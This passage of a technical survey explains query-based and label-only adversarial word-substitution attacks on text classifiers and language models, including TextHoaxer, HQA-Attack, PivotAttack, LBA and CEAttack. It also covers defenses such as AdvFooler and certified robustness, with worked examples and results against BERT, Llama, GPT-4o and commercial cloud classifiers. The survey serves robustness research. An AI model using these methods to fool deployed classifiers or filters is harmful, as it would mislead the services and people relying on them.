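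Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks, neither of which resembles BERT or Llama. One is a convolutional network with no softmax, no overlap between the groups of words its filters process and no negative weights in its final layer, and the proof covers only edits that raise the response of every filter. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and an activation function whose slope never increases.

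Interactions between words can violate submodularity. In the worked example, replacing "acting" with "playing" lowered the probability by 0.25 after "fine" had replaced "superb". Suppose the same edit would have lowered it by only 0.05, from 0.93 to 0.88, with "superb" still in the sentence. The edit would then have a larger effect after the other replacement than before it, which submodularity does not allow.

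Some of this effect comes from the softmax, which compresses differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), remove this compression. The edit changes the log-odds by 0.59 on its own and by 1.06 after "fine", so part of the effect is a real interaction between the words. The compression alone would not mislead a greedy search between two labels, because the edit that changes the probability most also changes the log-odds most.

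Redundant words are a greater difficulty. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", deleting either word may barely change the score because the other is enough to make the review positive. A ranking by deletion then places both words low, although replacing both might change the label. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) argue in *S-GBT* that particle swarm optimization is effective because it can find such combinations.

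Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers such as BERT may be approximately submodular. Their results give this some support, because keeping eight texts instead of one improved on full greedy search by only 3.2 percentage points on Yelp and 1.2 on MR. But the particle swarm beat full greedy search by 7.7 points on Yelp, which suggests that greedy search still misses some successful attacks because of interactions between word changes.

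### Defenses that spoil the scores

Greedy attacks depend on small differences between scores. Lei and colleagues found it hard to see the effect of replacing a single word because their convolutional victim model randomly switched off 5% of its units whenever it classified a text, which made the scores noisy. Some defenses interfere with the scores on purpose.

The simplest defense is to round the scores. If the classifier in the worked example returned one decimal place, the original sentence and the version without "acting" would both score 0.9, and the attacker could no longer tell that "acting" mattered. But deleting "superb" would still give 0.6, and replacing it with "fine" would give 0.7. Rounding therefore blocks the search only if the rounding steps are larger than the effect of most useful edits. A provider can also hide the scores entirely, leaving label-only access, but Guo and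 colleagues show that attackers can still find adversarial examples in that setting. Hiding the scores would also remove them for developers who use them to send uncertain cases to a person.

A third option is to randomize the scores. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvFooler, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to the victim's internal representation at every layer for every query. The paper shows that, for small noise, a word's importance score becomes a random variable centered on its original value. The variance grows with the amount of noise and with the victim's sensitivity to changes in its hidden layers. In one news item, the noise changed the most important word from "Airlines" to "Yesterday".

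The defender sets the noise as high as possible without losing more than about 1% of clean accuracy. The table gives the results for BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, which could change at most 10% of the words.

| | Without AdvFooler | With AdvFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.14% | 91.90% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.9% | 49.1% |
| Average queries | 439 | 2,759 |

The ranking takes the same number of queries in both cases. The extra queries come from the replacement stage, where the attack tries to replace words that matter less. The benefit was smaller on the shorter AG News texts, where accuracy under attack rose from 36.8% to 50.1%. AdvFooler added 2.6% to the time BERT needed to classify the IMDB test set.

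The main objection is that the noise hides the victim's errors without removing them. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could send each text several times and average the scores to get close to the original importance score, but they did not test such an attacker. Averaging k answers divides the variance by k, so ten queries per deletion would reduce the typical error to about a third. Ranking the words of a 215-word review would then take 2,150 queries instead of 215. Against an attacker who knows about it, the defense may mostly increase the number of queries an attack needs.

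A transfer attack would not use the noisy scores, and Hoang and colleagues did not test this either. The noise has to be weak enough not to change correct labels, so it probably also won't change a wrong label that the victim model assigns with high confidence.

AdvFooler also gives some protection against attacks that use only the predicted label. In one test, accuracy under such an attack rose from 58.3% to 85.7% at the highest noise level. Label-only attacks tend to end with texts that the victim only just misclassifies, so a little noise can change the prediction back to the correct label.

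### Certified robustness

A certified defense aims to prove that no permitted edit can change the label. Let A(x) be the set of all texts that an attacker can make from x by replacing words with permitted synonyms. The classifier is certifiably robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in A(x).

This condition does not depend on queries. If it holds, A(x) contains no adversarial examples, so an attacker cannot find one there even with access to every score or the model's weights.

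Checking every text in A(x) is impractical, so certified defenses calculate limits on the victim's output. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of vectors that the permitted synonyms cover and computes, layer by layer, the resulting range for each label's score. These ranges tend to be wider than necessary, so the method fails to certify many safe texts. Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and derives a guarantee from the statistics of the answers. This is slow. In the timing test by Hoang and colleagues, one such defense took 1,752 seconds to process a dataset that plain BERT classified in 75 seconds.

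Bouri and colleagues bound how quickly the output can change. If the synonyms shift the text's word vectors by δ, the score F_i for label i satisfies

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

Here M limits the slope of the output and T limits its curvature, meaning how much the slope can change. The second sum includes interactions between different words. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a raw score of 4.0 and "negative" a score of 1.0, and the right-hand side is at most 1.2 for both labels. Then "positive" cannot fall below 2.8 and "negative" cannot rise above 2.2, so the predicted label stays "positive". S-GBT adds M and T to the quantity that training minimizes, which pushes the network toward tighter limits.

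Bouri and colleagues call their results "certified robust accuracy", but they measured accuracy under three particular attacks. This is weaker evidence than the share of texts for which the bound proves that the label is safe. On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, their convolutional network kept the correct label for 90.7% of texts under particle swarm optimization, compared with 67.3% for an earlier method that limits only the slope.

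The paper calculates these percentages only over texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy was 63.3% for S-GBT and 72.8% for the earlier method. Multiplying each percentage by the method's clean accuracy gives an accuracy under attack over all texts of about 57% for S-GBT and 49% for the earlier method, a gain of 8 percentage points instead of 23.

Bouri and colleagues derive their bounds for convolutional and LSTM networks, which are much smaller and older than the language models now in use. A certificate also covers only a specified set of substitutions. In these experiments, each word could change to one of its eight nearest neighbors within a fixed distance in a space of word vectors. The certificate does not cover attacks that delete a word or use a substitute from outside that set, such as one proposed by BERT.

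## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Suppose the classifier from the worked example returns only labels. "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" stays positive whichever of the nine words the attacker deletes, so the attacker can't tell that "superb" matters more than "the". Replacing "superb" with "fine" also leaves the label positive, so the attacker has no reason to keep that edit. Without it, changing "acting" to "playing" doesn't change the label either.

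A label from a set of K can carry at most log₂ K bits of information per query. That is one bit for positive or negative, two bits for the four topics of AG News and 3.3 bits for the ten topics of Yahoo! Answers. An answer carries this much only if all the labels are equally likely. If an edit changes the label with probability p, the average information in learning whether it did so is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

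Learning whether an edit changed the label gives the attacker an average of 0.08 bits of information when one edit in 100 changes it, and one bit when half do. An attacker with few queries should therefore send texts whose labels are hard to predict. Changing one word of the original rarely produces such a text.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *TextHacker* that on the other side of the boundary, where the victim already misclassifies the text, swapping a few more words often brings the correct label back. Many attacks therefore begin with a misclassified text. Others begin with the original but mask many words at once, or sample whole combinations of replacements.

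Nearly all label-only attacks also rely on semantic similarity. The attacker computes it with a sentence encoder on their own computer, which requires no queries, and can use it to rank candidates that the victim gives the same label.

### Starting from a misclassified text

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) introduced the starting procedure that most later attacks share. Like TextFooler, it uses word vectors to find up to 50 synonyms for each word and excludes those with a different part of speech. It then replaces random words with random synonyms, one at a time, and queries the victim after each replacement. It stops when the label becomes wrong or when it has replaced 30% of the words. Later papers describe the same procedure without the 30% limit.

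The resulting text is usually poor, so the attack next restores some of the original words. It undoes each replacement on its own and queries the victim model. If the label stays wrong, that replacement was unnecessary. The attack sorts the unnecessary replacements by how much similarity undoing each one would recover, then undoes them in that order until the next restoration would bring back the correct label.

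Here is how this might go for the worked example, without the 30% limit. The labels are again invented.

| Query | Text sent to the victim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original sentence | Positive |
| 2 | "plot" replaced with "story" | Positive |
| 3 | "thin" also replaced with "slim" | Positive |
| 4 | "acting" also replaced with "playing" | Positive |
| 5 | "superb" also replaced with "fine" | Negative |
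| 6 | Text 5 with "plot" restored | Negative |
| 7 | Text 5 with "thin" restored | Negative |
| 8 | Text 5 with "acting" restored | Positive |
| 9 | Text 5 with "superb" restored | Positive |
| 10 | Text 5 with "plot" and "thin" restored | Negative |

The last text is the same one that the score-based attack found in 12 queries. The attacker learns from queries 6 to 9 which replacements matter, and could not have learned this by deleting single words from the original. But the attacker was lucky, because the label might have stayed positive after all four replacements if the random synonym for "superb" had been "magnificent".

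The attacks below differ in how they improve the starting text. The starting text determines whether an attack succeeds, so attacks that share it have equal success rates, and researchers compare them by perturbation rate and similarity.

**The genetic attack.** Maheshwary and colleagues' attack, which later papers call HLBB, HLGA or HLA, keeps a population of 30 misclassified texts and tries to make them more similar to the original. A mutation tries to restore one changed word to the original. If the victim then classifies the text correctly, the attack tries every synonym for that position and keeps the most similar text that the victim still misclassifies. A crossover builds a new text by choosing each word at random from one of two parents, and more similar texts are more likely to become parents. The attack repeats this for up to 100 generations.

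Mutations use most of the queries. One mutation can take 51 queries, one for the original word and 50 for synonyms, so a generation of 30 texts could take about 1,500.

With no fixed query budget, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.0% to 1.1% and changed 3.1% of the words. TextFooler, which uses the model's scores, reduced accuracy to 13.6% and changed 6.1% of the words. Labels alone are evidently enough to find good adversarial examples if the attacker can keep querying the model.

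On IMDB, the starting texts had 20.1% of their words changed. Restoring words alone reduced this to 6.0%, the genetic search alone to 4.2%, and the two steps together to 3.1%. Without restoring words first, the genetic search ran at least five times more slowly because it had many more changed positions to work on.

**TextHoaxer.** Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *TextHoaxer*, object that a population wastes queries by repeating the same operations on many texts. Their attack improves a single text. It represents the changes as a matrix P with one row for each word, where row p_i is the difference between the vectors of the substitute and the original word. A row of zeros means that the word is unchanged. The attack then minimizes

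L = −λ₁ sim(x, x′) + λ₂ Σ ‖p_i‖² + λ₃ Σ |γ_i|,

where γ_i is the magnitude of the change to word i. The second term keeps each substitute close to the original word, and the third pushes small changes to zero, which restores the original word.

To find a direction of improvement, TextHoaxer adds a small random matrix to P and turns the result back into words. If v′ is the new text, u_i is the random change to row i and β is the size of the step, the estimated gradient for that row is

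g_i = −[(sim(x, v′) − sim(x, x′)) / β] · u_i.

The attack moves P in the same direction as the random step if that step made the text more similar to the original, and in the opposite direction if it made the text less similar. The gradient in this formula is that of the similarity measure, not of the victim. The attack queries the victim only for labels, to check that each text is still misclassified. To build v′, it starts from the original and replaces words one by one until the label is wrong. It repeats this for every random step.

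Ye and colleagues also ran TextFooler with labels in place of scores, starting from the same misclassified texts and with a limit of 1,000 queries. Against BERT on MR, its results had an average similarity of 0.567, compared with 0.673 for TextHoaxer. TextFooler had no good way to choose between synonyms without probabilities.

*LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also estimates gradients from labels. The attack alternates between discrete word substitutions and continuous vectors. It moves the text toward the decision boundary, estimates a gradient there from random samples, and looks for replacement words that match the gradient's direction. Most of the queries go to estimating the gradient, and they are wasted if the estimate is inaccurate.

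*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes the restoration step. The earlier attacks rank the restorations by similarity once and then work down the list, although each restored word changes the effect of the others. HQA-Attack recalculates the ranking after every restoration. Calculating similarity takes no queries, but each new round may take more queries to check labels. For ten changed words, the step takes between 10 and 55 queries.

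The attack then improves the replacements for the words it could not restore. For each one, it tries five random synonyms and keeps the best one that leaves the label wrong, which the paper calls the transition word. It looks up five synonyms of the transition word and computes, without any queries, which of them would make the text more similar to the original. It then takes a weighted average of the differences between their vectors to get a direction. Among the synonyms of the original word that keep the label wrong, it picks the one closest to this direction. Testing synonyms takes up to 55 queries per word, which is most of the queries in this step.

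The table compares the four attacks against BERT with 1,000 queries, using the results that Liu and colleagues report. "Changed" is the perturbation rate.

| Attack | Main use of queries | MR: similarity | MR: changed | IMDB: similarity | IMDB: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Testing synonyms for a whole population | 0.625 | 14.5% | 0.832 | 5.6% |
| TextHoaxer | Rebuilding a misclassified text after each random step | 0.673 | 11.9% | 0.847 | 5.2% |
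| LeapAttack | Estimating a gradient near the boundary | 0.616 | 14.6% | 0.840 | 5.0% |
| HQA-Attack | Restoring words and testing synonyms | 0.742 | 11.1% | 0.892 | 3.6% |

The gradient methods improve on the genetic attack only slightly, and on MR LeapAttack does a little worse. HQA-Attack does best throughout, but its elaborate search for a direction explains little of the lead on long texts. When Liu and colleagues replaced that search with a random choice among synonyms that kept the wrong label, the share of changed words on IMDB rose only from 3.3% to 3.9%. Leaving out the restoration step raised it to 17.2%. (The victim in this test was a convolutional network.)

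The HQA-Attack paper also reports attacks on the commercial text classifiers of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, with 100 film reviews and at most 350 queries each. HQA-Attack reached an average similarity of 0.818 on Google's service while changing 7.1% of the words, and 0.834 on Alibaba's while changing 6.2%. The attack on Google's service ignored the confidence values that Google returns with its labels, so the results understate what a developer with an account could do.

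**TextHacker.** The attacks above use each label only to accept or reject the current text. Yu and colleagues also use it to update a table of weights for every candidate word at every position. When a swap leaves the label wrong, the new word's weight rises by r and the old word's falls by 2r, so the total for that position falls by r. When a swap brings back the correct label, the signs reverse and the total rises by r. A high total therefore marks a position where swaps have tended to bring back the correct label. TextHacker mostly restores or replaces words at other positions, and it occasionally combines two texts to escape a dead end.

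With a budget of 2,000 queries, TextHacker succeeded on 63.2% of AG News texts against BERT, and the genetic attack succeeded on 54.7%. Particle swarm optimization succeeded on only 45.8%, even though it had access to the model's scores. It can take more than 20,000 queries on a longer text, so 2,000 may have been too few for it to benefit much from the scores.

### Estimating which words matter from label changes

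An attack that starts from a heavily changed text uses much of its query budget to bring the text back closer to the original. The positions it changes also depend on the random start. Zhu and colleagues instead start from the original text and try to recover the word importance ranking that TextFooler gets from scores.

Their attack, LimeAttack, adapts LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions. It makes copies of the text in which a mask token hides several random words at once, and it sends every copy to the victim. Removing several words changes the label much more often than removing one. The attack then fits a linear model to the labels,

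g(X) = θ₀ + Σ θ_i · I(word i is present),

where I is 1 if the copy contains the word and 0 if it does not. Copies that resemble the original more closely count for more in the fit. The coefficient θ_i serves as the importance of word i.

Suppose the attacker makes nine masked copies of "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". The classifier labels all four copies that contain "superb" as positive, but only one of the five that lack it. If the other words are masked equally often in both groups, the coefficient for "superb" will be close to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Copies with and without "but" would have similar shares of positive labels, so its coefficient would be near zero.

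LimeAttack makes only as many copies of the text as it has words. The model it fits to them has one more coefficient than that, so the labels alone cannot determine the coefficients, and the fit also relies on a penalty on complex solutions. The ranking is therefore rough. Zhu and colleagues found that more advanced explanation methods and decision trees did no better with so few queries.

The attack then replaces the highest-ranked words and uses beam search to keep about ten altered texts at a time. It has no score for choosing them, and the most similar texts are often the least likely to change the label. LimeAttack therefore keeps the three most similar texts, the three least similar and three at random. On MR, with a budget of 1,000 queries, this mixture succeeded against BERT on 39.3% of texts, compared with 35.8% when keeping only the most similar texts and 31.5% when keeping only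 the least similar.

Ranking the words also helped. When words were chosen at random instead, the success rate fell to 30.1% on MR and from 36.5% to 32.1% on SST-2. At a budget of 100 queries, LimeAttack had a small lead over attacks that start from a misclassified text. Against BERT, LimeAttack succeeded on 29.2% of MR reviews, and TextHoaxer, one of these attacks, succeeded on 27.0%.

### PivotAttack

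A linear model gives each word a separate coefficient and cannot represent words that work together. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues) looks for a group of words that is enough to hold the label in place, which the paper calls a pivot set. For a set of words S, the retention precision is

p_S = E[1(f(x) = f(z))].

Here z is a random text that keeps every word in S and replaces some of the others with a marker for an unknown word. The indicator 1(·) is 1 if the victim gives z the same label as the original x, and 0 otherwise. So p_S is the probability that hiding random words outside S leaves the label unchanged. If 18 out of 20 such texts keep the label, the estimate of p_S is 0.9.

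The attack wants the smallest set that satisfies

P(p_S ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where τ is the required precision and δ is the accepted risk of error. It builds the set one word at a time. In the paper's example, the film review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the word "great" has the highest retention precision of any single word, but it falls short of τ. Adding "character" brings the pair above τ, and the two words become the pivot set.

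**Choosing a word with few queries.** A text of L words gives L candidates for the first word of the set. Estimating each one accurately would take many queries, so PivotAttack treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines, called arms, with unknown payout rates and wants to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. Here, each candidate set is an arm, and each pull is one query with a random text that keeps the words in that set. The reward is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes.

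An algorithm called KL-LUCB decides which arm to pull. It surrounds each estimate p̂ with an interval that contains every value q for which

d(p̂, q) < β / N,

where N is the number of pulls of that arm and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

d(p, q) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

This divergence measures how poorly a true rate of q would explain an observed rate of p. β grows slowly as the search continues. For β = 3 and an estimate of 0.9, the interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.99 after 20 pulls and from about 0.81 to 0.96 after 100.

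The algorithm divides the candidates into leaders and rivals. In each round it pulls the leader with the lowest lower bound and the rival with the highest upper bound, since these two are the most likely to be in the wrong groups. It stops when the rival's upper bound no longer exceeds the leader's lower bound by more than a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen set is then within ε of the best candidate. If the chosen set's interval still contains τ, the attack keeps pulling that arm until it is clear whether the set qualifies.

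With realistic budgets, the search rarely gets this far. A budget of 100 queries allows an average of five pulls per candidate word in a 20-word review, and a 152-word Yelp review has more than 100 candidates. PivotAttack therefore limits the search to a fixed share of the budget and then takes the set with the best estimate. If the search stops early because of this limit, the formal guarantee does not apply.

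Before the search begins, the attack also masks words at random without protecting any. It skips the search for that text if the label almost always stays the same, meaning that the lower bound on how often it does so exceeds a threshold.

**Replacing the words.** PivotAttack takes candidate synonyms for each pivot word from the usual word vectors and prefers the text most similar to the original. It rejects any text whose perturbation rate is above

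h = min(h_max, h_base + B_rm / L),

where B_rm is the number of queries left. If the budget outlasts the pivot words, the attack continues with the remaining words, in the order of their estimated retention precision.

Replacing the words in a pivot set S may not change the label, because a high p_S shows that those words are sufficient to hold the label, not that they are necessary. In the earlier example of a review that calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", the search could stop at "superb", and replacing that word would leave "brilliant" in place. The later pass over the other words can correct this if enough queries remain.

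The paper tests what each part of the attack contributes by removing the parts one at a time. The figures below are success rates against an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, with 100 queries.

| Version | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 16.8% | 50.6% |
| Random words instead of the pivot set | 13.7% | 46.0% |
| Perturbation limit fixed at 10% | 14.4% | 47.2% |
| Remaining words in random order | 16.6% | 50.2% |

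The pivot set matters most, but using random words instead still gives about nine-tenths of the full success rate on MR. The adjustable perturbation limit matters nearly as much. For a 20-word text, B_rm / L is above 1 while more than 20 queries remain, so the limit stays at h_max for most of the attack. Part of the gain over a fixed 10% limit may simply come from letting the attack change more words.

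In a further test of the search with 300 queries, removing the bandit algorithm lowered success on MR from 49.8% to 46.3%, and removing the early check on random masking lowered it to 47.9%. The early check may help by letting the attack go straight to replacing words in difficult texts, with the queries it saved. Giving up on those texts could not add successes, because each text has its own budget. Leaving out the extra pulls that settle whether a set exceeds τ made almost no difference (49.5%), which the paper explains by noting that the attack rarely reaches that step.

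Against BERT with 100 queries, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of MR reviews and LimeAttack on 40.1%. On Yelp, PivotAttack succeeded on only 9.7%, the same as the best competing attack. PivotAttack also had the highest success rate in nearly all the tests on prompted and fine-tuned language models. Zhu and colleagues report 29.2% for LimeAttack on MR with the same type of victim model and query budget, so success rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

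### Sampling whole combinations of changes

Guo and colleagues argue that most label-only attacks are greedy. These attacks settle one position at a time and do not go back, which rules out combinations of replacements that might have been better. Like other label-only attacks, their attack, LBA, starts from a misclassified text, but it then moves among combinations of replacements and can revisit any position that the random start changed.

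The method borrows from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is too complex to sample directly. In each round, LBA picks one of the changed positions at random and inserts a random synonym. It then decides, before it queries the victim, whether the new text is worth a query. For this it uses a target function,

π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x),

where A stands for "aggressiveness", the likelihood of a wrong label, and Q for quality.

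Aggressiveness comes from the history of the attack. Let f(j) be the number of times that a change at position j has produced a wrong label so far. Then

A(x′) = exp(f(j)) / Σ exp(f(t)),

where j is the position that LBA has just changed and the sum runs over all positions t. A position with three such changes gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of a position with one. The gap widens quickly, and a lead of five makes the factor 148. TextHacker's weights pass through a function that levels off, because Yu and colleagues found that large gaps could trap the search. LBA has no such safeguard in this formula, although its random choice of positions keeps some variety.

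Quality is a weighted sum of four measures: the reduction in changed words since the starting text (0.50), semantic similarity (0.25), grammar (0.15) and perplexity (0.10). Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, here GPT-2, and is higher for less fluent text. The printed formula adds the perplexity term, which would reward less fluent text, so it may contain a sign error.

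LBA compares the new text x′ with the current text x* through the acceptance rate

α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) · g(x′ | x*)]),

where g stands for the probability of moving from one text to the other. It draws a random number between 0 and a constant β, and it queries the victim only if α is larger. Suppose that β is 1 and the two g terms cancel out. A text with a higher target value than the current one always gets a query, and a text with half the current value gets one half of the time. Rejected texts cost nothing. If the label of an accepted text is wrong, the attack restores any words it can and continues from there.

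Guo and colleagues appeal to the proof that Metropolis–Hastings samples eventually follow the target distribution, but LBA does not clearly meet the proof's conditions. LBA picks positions and synonyms at random yet computes g from semantic similarity, so g is not the true probability of a move. A long-run guarantee would also mean little with only 50 or 100 queries, so the case for LBA rests on its experiments.

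The table gives the share of words that each attack on BERT changed under the paper's smallest budget, which Guo and colleagues call "tiny". On each dataset, all five attacks have the same success rate because they share a starting procedure.

| Dataset | Queries | Success rate | Genetic | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.66% | 30.95% | 21.56% | 23.63% | 25.15% | 14.03% |
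| AG News | 100 | 77.97% | 39.32% | 25.42% | 31.76% | 33.65% | 14.30% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.13% | 34.22% | 17.22% | 23.03% | 23.68% | 8.15% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.31% | 22.87% | 14.14% | 19.88% | 17.85% | 4.21% |

LBA changes far fewer words than the others on every dataset. On MR, it still changes about three words in a 20-word review on average, more than the 10% that Zhu and colleagues allow. The high success rates depend on counting texts with this many changes as successes, and they don't measure whether a reader would still give those texts their original labels.

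On short texts, LBA's advantage shrinks as the query budget grows. With 150 queries on MR, LBA changed 12.05% of the words and HQA-Attack 14.42%, and their semantic similarity was almost equal (0.8741 and 0.8735). On IMDB with 1,000 queries, the gap was still wide: LBA changed 3.68% of the words and HQA-Attack 10.14%. But Liu and colleagues report that HQA-Attack changed only 3.6% with the same dataset, type of victim model and budget. The other three older attacks also did worse in the tests by Guo and colleagues than in those by Liu and colleagues, so Guo and colleagues may have used a more resistant version of BERT or harder reviews. LBA has a clear lead in their tests, but the size of that lead may not carry over to other conditions.

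Both parts of the target function contribute to the result. In a test on MR, LBA with only the quality term changed 16.57% of the words, and 21.77% of its accepted texts received a wrong label. With only aggressiveness, the share of wrong labels rose to 30.56%, but the attack changed 19.59% of the words. The full method changed 14.03%, with wrong labels for 28.84% of accepted texts. At that rate, the formula at the start of this section gives 0.87 bits for each query, compared with 0.08 when one edit in 100 changes the label. (The paper says that this test used 100 queries on each text, but the results for the full method match those for 50.)

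Guo and colleagues also attacked three language models that classified reviews from a prompt, again with 50 queries on MR and 200 on Yelp. They call the third model GPT-4o but give its identifier as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20". "TTS" stands for text-to-speech, and such models produce audio rather than written labels, so it is unclear which OpenAI model they attacked.

| Victim model | Dataset | Success rate | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by the other three attacks |
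|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | MR | 89.58% | 14.88% | 21.03–25.22% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Yelp | 63.11% | 12.94% | 27.86–29.25% |
| Vicuna (7B) | MR | 96.61% | 11.37% | 14.77–16.34% |
| Vicuna (7B) | Yelp | 74.69% | 9.76% | 22.96–23.82% |
| "GPT-4o" | MR | 71.68% | 19.78% | 31.77–33.17% |
| "GPT-4o" | Yelp | 50.74% | 22.31% | 31.35–34.63% |

The other three attacks are TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack. All the attacks succeeded less often against the OpenAI model than against the two open-weight models, and they had to change more words to mislead it. On Yelp, even LBA changed more than a fifth of the words, or about 34 in a review of average length. Some of the replacements are plainly wrong. In one restaurant review that misled Llama 2, LBA turned "top notch" into "top buttocks".

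## Asking the model how confident it is

An attacker who writes the prompt for a language model but can't see its scores can ask the model to state its confidence and use the reply instead. Formento and colleagues call their version of this attack CEAttack, where "CE" stands for confidence elicitation.

### How CEAttack works

CEAttack sends two prompts for each text. The first asks the model for k guesses at the label, and the second lists those guesses and asks the model to rate its confidence in each as Lowest, Low, Medium, High or Highest. The attack converts the levels to values from 1 to 5 and combines them with the guesses into one number per label.

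To combine them it uses a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. Each label c has a parameter α_c, which works like a weighted count of votes. The mean proportion for the label is

μ_c = α_c / Σ α_j,

where the sum runs over all the parameters. CEAttack treats μ_c as the probability of label c and takes the label with the highest mean as the model's prediction.

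The paper describes the vote count only briefly. On one reading, each guess adds 1 plus the value of its level to the total for its label, and the denominator includes an extra 1 that belongs to no label. The table applies this rule to the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", with invented replies and only five guesses.

| Text | Guesses and levels | α positive | α negative | μ positive |
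|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | Positive: Highest, High, High, Medium. Negative: Low | 20 | 3 | 20/24 = 0.83 |
| "superb" replaced with "fine" | Positive: High, Medium, Medium. Negative: Medium, Low | 13 | 7 | 13/21 = 0.62 |
| "acting" also replaced with "playing" | Positive: Medium, Low. Negative: High, Medium, Medium | 7 | 13 | 7/21 = 0.33 |

The first replacement leaves the label positive but lowers the mean from 0.83 to 0.62, so the attack keeps "fine". The next replacement changes the label.

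CEAttack's score is closer to a poll of 20 guesses than to a plain statement of confidence, because the mean μ depends more on how the model divides its guesses than on the confidence levels it attaches to them. If all 20 guesses are positive, μ for "positive" is 120/121 (0.992) when every level is Highest and 40/41 (0.976) when every level is Lowest. The levels matter mainly as weights when the guesses disagree.

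CEAttack randomly chooses up to five words and tries up to ten synonyms for each, discarding any text whose meaning is too far from the original. If a synonym lowers the mean for the current label, the attack keeps it and moves on to the next word. In one film review from the paper, replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised the score for "negative" from 0.13 to 0.33, and replacing "look" with "heed" raised it to 0.78. In the altered review, the film is "a blithely serious heed at young women".

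### Results on three datasets

Formento and colleagues attacked two open-weight models, Llama 3 (8B) and Mistral (7B), using 500 texts each from SST-2, AG News and StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several unstated reasoning steps to answer. They prompted the model for 20 guesses on SST-2 and AG News and six on StrategyQA. Their comparison included TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, both label-only attacks that start from a misclassified text. The table gives attack success rates.

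| Model | Dataset | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | CEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | SST-2 | 8.43% | 9.73% | 19.73% |
| Llama 3 | AG News | 19.41% | 26.71% | 30.74% |
| Llama 3 | StrategyQA | 24.67% | 29.67% | 45.67% |
| Mistral | SST-2 | 16.08% | 14.08% | 17.94% |
| Mistral | AG News | 26.43% | 20.00% | 38.33% |
| Mistral | StrategyQA | 26.23% | 30.99% | 39.26% |

CEAttack has the highest success rate in every row, although on SST-2 with Mistral it leads TextHoaxer by less than two percentage points. In a smaller test on GPT-4o, CEAttack succeeded on 14.58% of SST-2 texts and SSPAttack on 5.32%. A stronger version of CEAttack, which first ranked the words and then tried up to 50 synonyms for each of ten, reached 28.42%.

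These results do not show how much of the lead comes from the stated confidence. Formento and colleagues also ran CEAttack on about 100 texts per dataset with a limit of one changed word. Confidence cannot guide that version, because the attack either changes the label with one synonym or fails. It still succeeded on 11.8% of SST-2 texts with Llama 3, compared with 20.0% when it could change five words. On StrategyQA the rates were 23.8% and 52.3%. Some of the gain from extra words must come from having more chances to find one synonym that changes the label by itself. A control that tried the same synonyms but ignored the confidence would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include one.

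Better evidence that the signal is useful comes from testing the order in which CEAttack tries words. Formento and colleagues ranked words by how much deleting each one changed the elicited confidence, adapting TextFooler's deletion method. With Llama 3, using this ranking instead of a random order raised the attack's success rate from 19.73% to 28.32% on SST-2 and from 30.74% to 34.09% on AG News, but lowered it slightly on StrategyQA, from 45.67% to 44.82%. With Mistral, success rose by 5 to 11 points on all three datasets. The ranking takes extra queries, and it can help only if the replies contain some information about which words matter.

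### What counts as a query

On SST-2 with Llama 3, CEAttack's successful attacks took an average of 25.6 queries, while SSPAttack's took 83.0. Over all attempts, including failures, CEAttack averaged more queries than SSPAttack (21.8 versus 11.1).

The two averages differ because SSPAttack stops early when it fails. If both averages cover the texts used for the success rate, its failed attempts took only about three queries each on this dataset and three or four on the other two. SSPAttack apparently stopped because it could not find an acceptable misclassified text to start from, while CEAttack used many more queries on its own failures. The success rates in the table therefore do not compare the attacks at equal query budgets.

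Dividing the average number of queries per attempt by the success rate gives the total queries used per success. On SST-2, the totals are nearly equal, at about 111 for CEAttack and 114 for SSPAttack. CEAttack keeps a modest advantage on AG News (139 versus 163) and StrategyQA (19 versus 27).

That advantage also depends on what counts as one query. The paper's appendix defines queries as the number of model calls and says elsewhere that confidence elicitation needs only one call per altered text. But the prompts it prints are two requests, and the second contains the model's reply to the first. If the count treats each pair as one query, the number of calls is twice as high, or about 221 per success on SST-2. Each pair also makes the model write 20 guesses and 20 confidence levels, while a label-only attack needs one word, so the two attacks would cost very different amounts if the provider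 charges by the token.

### Who can ask

Formento and colleagues consider systems that report a confidence as part of their normal output, and attackers who have free-form access to the model and can write the request. A developer who calls a model such as GPT-6 Astra has this free-form access. An end user whose text goes into a product's fixed prompt usually has neither free-form access nor a reported confidence.

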